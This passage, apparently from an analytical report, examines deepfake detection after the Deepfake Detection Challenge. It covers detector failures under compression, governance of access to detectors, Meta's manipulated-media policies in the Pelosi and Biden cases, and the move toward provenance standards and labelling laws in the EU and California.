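Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, went further towards separating the causes of failure. They assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them generated or altered by AI, and repeatedly compressed them to imitate reposting on platforms such as TikTok and WhatsApp. When the 18 detectors were limited to wrongly flagging 1% of the real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

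Some detectors failed before any compression. Skyra-RL's AUC, for example, fell from 0.74 to 0.63 when only the generators and subject matter changed. WaveRep relies on faint traces that generators leave in the pixels. Its AUC dropped from 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of compression, because compression erased those traces. Training on newer fakes may help a detector like Skyra-RL, but it cannot restore traces lost to compression when a video is reposted.

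## What detection is for: access to tools, platform rules and provenance

Someone who comes across a suspicious video may want to know whether AI made it, whether it is misleading, and where it came from. The contest's detectors were built to detect only face swaps made with AI. They were not designed to catch the slowed-down Pelosi clip, which misled people without any AI, but they could flag an obvious face-swap parody that misleads nobody.

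Many misleading videos are old footage with a false description. WITNESS (2020) cites a survey of fact-checks from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 59% of the videos were existing footage that someone had reworked or put in the wrong context. One clip supposedly showed the market in Wuhan linked to the first cases, but it came from Indonesia. A perfect deepfake detector would have labeled that clip as real, which might have made the false claim more convincing.

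### How much the steering committee could change

The Partnership on AI announced its Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity on the same day the contest was announced. It said the committee would independently oversee the contest, including its governance and scoring. The nine members were Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times, WITNESS, First Draft (a non-profit that helped journalists check online material) and XPRIZE (a foundation that runs prize contests).

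The Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity*, published on the day the contest opened, credits the committee with helping to shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the terms of access to the finished models. It had no say in the dataset because, according to WITNESS, the Partnership set up the committee too late.

This was a serious limit, because a detector could not score higher for handling a kind of video that the test did not contain. In *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs*, WITNESS had said it wanted detectors that people outside the US and Europe could use, that could explain their results, and that worked on the compressed, partly altered clips journalists receive. The contest's rules did little for the first two aims, and the third depended largely on the dataset.

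The committee's report came out on 12 March 2020, while entries were still open. Leibowicz (2020), in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, introduced it as six insights with recommendations for future work. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), the committee's main advice was that detectors should help people decide which videos to examine, alongside the methods that fact-checkers already use, and that organisers should consult outside groups early enough to influence the dataset, budget time for this, agree on goals at the start and give members reading before meetings. Given WITNESS's account, the advice about timing was probably a comment on the contest.

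The committee also proposed that the winners publish their methods but hold back their code and models for perhaps six months to a year, according to the Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*. Trusted organisations would get a licence to use the code and models immediately.

| Advice from the committee or its report | What happened in the contest |
|---|---|
| Consult outside groups before building the dataset | Facebook built the dataset without the committee |
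| Allow for the rarity of fakes when scoring | Log loss on a half-fake test set decided the ranking |
| Reward detectors that explain their results, and spend some prize money on design | Log loss alone decided the ranking |
| Delay the public release of code | Prize-winners had to make their work open source, and Facebook announced no delay |
| Have experts try to defeat the detectors | Three universities did so before the release |

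The universities were Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich, according to Facebook. Some of the other advice probably came too late to affect a contest that was already running, so the table does not show that promises were broken. But it suggests that the committee had little power over the most important decisions. Facebook paid for the contest, made the data, ran the final test and had a seat on the committee. When the team All Faces Are Real lost first place, it described a dispute with Facebook and Kaggle in its statement, not a ruling by independent overseers.

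WITNESS was pleased that many of the recommendations reflected its concerns, but it remained worried about access to detection tools outside rich countries. The committee's work may have mattered more after the contest, when the Partnership began asking journalists and human-rights workers what they needed from detectors.

### Who should have access to detectors

The argument over releasing code is an example of what Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) call the "detection dilemma" in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*: the more accessible a detector is, the more easily people can circumvent it. Two of them had direct links to the contest. Leibowicz led the Partnership's work on it, and McGregor was at XPRIZE.

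A developer can choose among five levels of exposure for a deepfake detector. It can publish the trained detector for anyone to run, or offer an online service that anyone can query. It can publish the design but keep back the trained weights, the numbers the network learned from its examples. It can restrict the service to approved users, or keep the detector private and even secret. Each step towards privacy gives forgers less information about what the detector misses.

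In May 2020, the Partnership held workshops with about 40 people from journalism, human rights and technology. One expert there thought that someone with unlimited access to a detector could beat it within a day. The platforms cited this danger as their reason for not sharing detection methods widely.

There are still good reasons to give journalists and human-rights groups access to detection tools. Platforms often rely on local reporters and fact-checkers to judge what a video means, who cannot check it properly without these tools. Human-rights groups need them to defend genuine footage when a government dismisses it as fake. Leibowicz and colleagues add that too much secrecy would slow research, so most defenders would fall behind the forgers.

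There is also less reason to keep detectors secret if they perform poorly. Leibowicz and colleagues note that the entry that topped the contest's public leaderboard fell to 905th place on the private test set, although nobody had made that set's internet clips to fool the entrants' detectors.

One proposal is to share detectors in tiers. A small number of trusted organisations would get the strongest ones, and journalists would get weaker versions through groups that verify their identity and train them. If a video seemed likely to cause serious harm, journalists could pass it to someone with a better detector. Stray, Ovadya and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology*, develop this last idea as "detection on demand". A small newsroom could get an answer without holding the software, which would make a leak much less likely.

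This seems the most practical way around the dilemma, but somebody has to pay the intermediary groups and decide whom they serve. Stray and colleagues point out that large companies hold many of the best detectors, while the ones open to everybody are the easiest to beat. A badly run system of approved users could leave reporters in poorer countries with the weak tools they already have. Stray and colleagues leave open who should choose the users.

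Training users is as important as giving them access to detectors, because a detector's score can mislead people about unfamiliar fakes, as it did in Groh and colleagues' experiments.

Some journalists instead wanted a reverse video search, which would find earlier copies of a clip and so help to show where it came from. At WITNESS's meeting in Brazil, participants said that platforms still gave them no easy way to check whether a video was an old clip with a new caption, and that deepfake detection was a "luxury" until they had one.

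### Facebook's rule of January 2020

Facebook announced its rule on manipulated video on 6 January 2020. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the main passages. Facebook would remove a video only if it met both of these conditions:

- Someone had edited or generated it in a way that an average person would not notice, and it would probably mislead people into thinking that its subject had said words they never said.
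- AI had merged, replaced or superimposed material in the video so that it looked authentic.

The rule exempted parody and satire, as well as edits that only left out words or changed their order. That last exemption was hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, since rearranging a person's words can reverse what they meant.

Facebook's other rules still applied. Monika Bickert, its head of content policy, testified before a committee of the US Congress two days later. Bickert (2020), in *Testimony of Monika Bickert*, gave the example of a fake nude video of a celebrity, which Facebook would remove under its nudity rules. Most deepfakes at the time were pornographic, so they fell under those rules rather than the new rule. The new rule did apply to advertising. Newcomb (2020) reported in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and Mouse’ Game* that politicians could still lie in their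 Facebook ads but could not use deepfakes to do it.

Independent fact-checkers could review misleading videos that the rule did not cover. If they rated a video false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and added a warning. Bickert argued that removing such videos would leave copies elsewhere online without a warning.

The contest's detectors were a poor match for this rule, which was about words. The contest focused on faces and did not count artificial voices as fakes, although they are an obvious way to make someone appear to say something they never said. Even with a detector that made no mistakes in the contest, a moderator would still have had to work out what the person in the video had really said.

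Facebook told Reuters that the Pelosi video would stay up under the new rule. Drew Hammill, Pelosi's spokesman, replied that the real problem was Facebook's refusal to stop disinformation, as Firstpost's *Facebook's decision to remove manipulated videos dismissed by speaker Pelosi* reported. Hammill had a point, because the rule did not cover the best-known misleading video on the platform. But Facebook had limited the video's spread and shown warnings after a fact-checker rated it.

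### The Biden video and the move to labels

The rule was harder to apply in a case about President Joe Biden. In October 2022 Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had indicated, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone later looped footage of the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second version with a caption that called Biden a paedophile.

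Another user complained, but Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, left the post up. The complaint eventually reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts. The Board's rulings on posts are binding on Meta, but its policy recommendations are not.

| Condition for removal | Pelosi video | Biden video |
|---|---|---|
| AI altered the video | No | No |
| It seems to show someone saying words they never said | No, the words were Pelosi's own | No, it misrepresents an action |
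| The edit would escape an average viewer | Probably, for many viewers | No, the loop was obvious |
| What Facebook did | Left it up with warnings | Left it up without a label |

The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), issued on 5 February, upheld Meta's decision because the video clearly fell outside the rule. But the Board called the rule "incoherent". It saw no good reason for the rule to cover invented words but not invented actions, or video but not audio. It also objected that the rule depended on the editing method, since edits made with ordinary software can mislead people just as well as those made with AI.

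The Board asked Meta to extend the rule to all of these cases and to state which harms it was meant to prevent. It also asked the company to label, rather than remove, altered media that broke no other rule. The milder penalty suits the wider scope because a rule that covers every misleading edit would catch a great deal of satire and ordinary political argument, and a mistaken label does less damage to free expression than a mistaken removal.

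The case also exposed a weakness in Facebook's reliance on fact-checkers. Fact-checkers had rated other posts with the same video, but each rating covered the video and its caption together, so none carried over to this post. The post had only about 30 views, too few to get a review of its own. The Board therefore wanted labels to apply to the video itself and to every identical copy.

In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed Meta's promise to carry out all three recommendations. Meta began labeling a wider range of video, audio and images in May 2024. The labels first read "Made with AI" and soon appeared on photographs that people had only retouched. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", according to PhoneArena's *Meta changes AI generated content label*, and let users tap the label for details.

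Meta's *Labeling AI Content* still described this system in July 2026. Meta had begun applying the label when it found standard technical markers of AI in an image or when the person posting it disclosed the use of AI. A fake with neither could therefore go unlabelled. The label also indicates only that AI was involved, so it would not inform viewers about the edits in the Pelosi or Biden videos. The Board had asked for labels on misleading edits of every kind.

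Meta relied on fact-checkers for those videos. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, which had put a warning on the Pelosi video, and use notes written by users instead.

### The turn to provenance

When Facebook published the contest's results in June 2020, it suggested that researchers look beyond the images to "context, provenance, and other signals". Provenance is a record of a piece of media's origin and edits. In the most common design, a camera or editing program writes this record and adds a digital signature. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so software can detect later changes to the file or the record.

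A provenance record lets an honest publisher show that a video is its own, whereas a detector looks for signs of forgery in a video of unknown origin. Provenance does not depend on recognizing new forging methods, which the contest's detectors failed to do.

It would be easy to conclude that the contest's poor results pushed the industry towards provenance, but the dates do not support this:

| Date | Event |
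|---|---|
| September 2019 | The Partnership on AI names "authenticating trusted media" as a need when it launches the steering committee |
| November 2019 | Adobe announces the Content Authenticity Initiative with The New York Times and Twitter |
| December 2019 | The contest opens |
| April 2020 | WITNESS describes its work on both detection and provenance |
| June 2020 | Facebook publishes the contest's results |
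| September 2020 | Microsoft releases a deepfake detector together with provenance tools |
| February 2021 | Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write a common standard |

Work on provenance began before anyone had entered the contest, and some of the same organisations were involved in both. Microsoft, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times ran Project Origin, which developed provenance records for news, and all four sat on the contest's steering committee. Sam Gregory of WITNESS co-wrote the Content Authenticity Initiative's 2020 white paper. XPRIZE also mentioned concerns about provenance when it joined the committee.

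The results probably strengthened an existing case for provenance. In May 2020, before they came out, participants in the Partnership's workshops had asked for tools to trace where media came from. In July the Partnership used the detectors' poor scores to argue that nobody should rely on detectors alone, and called for tracing tools in the same article. Microsoft's release in September shows that companies could pursue both detection and provenance. Microsoft gave the detector to news organisations and political campaigns through a partner, Reality Defender, instead of releasing it to everyone, which was close to the controlled access that the committee had favoured.

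The most basic weakness of provenance is that a missing record does not show that a video is fake. Most genuine videos have never had a record, and a file can lose its record when a website processes it or someone takes a screenshot. A video with a valid record can also mislead. The clip of the Indonesian market could have had one and still misled anyone who believed the caption without checking the record for the place or date.

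A record that identifies the camera or its owner could also put the person filming at risk, such as a witness to police violence. Leibowicz and colleagues support adding marks to AI-generated media but warn that some designs could endanger journalists and human-rights defenders. They expect such marks to work against people who use ordinary apps, but not against a government with its own engineers. The marks are still useful, because most people who make fakes depend on software someone else wrote.

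In 2023 the Partnership on AI launched a set of voluntary practices for companies that build AI tools and for people who create or distribute AI-generated media. By the time it published *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, 18 organisations supported the practices, and each had written a case study on using them.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some marking compulsory. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form software can read, and people who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter duties for art and satire. The Act's definition of a deepfake is much wider than the contest's and includes AI-made images, audio and video of people, places or events that falsely appear authentic. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market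 more time to add the marks.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, requires companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in its output. They must also offer the public a free tool that checks whether their own system made a given file. Looking for a mark the company added is much easier than recognizing an unknown fake, but a negative result doesn't show that a video is real, because another company's system may have made it.

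From January 2027, the amended law also requires large platforms to show users any provenance information they find in a file, and bars them from knowingly removing it where keeping it is technically feasible. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires a label on the slowed-down Pelosi clip, because nobody used AI to make it.
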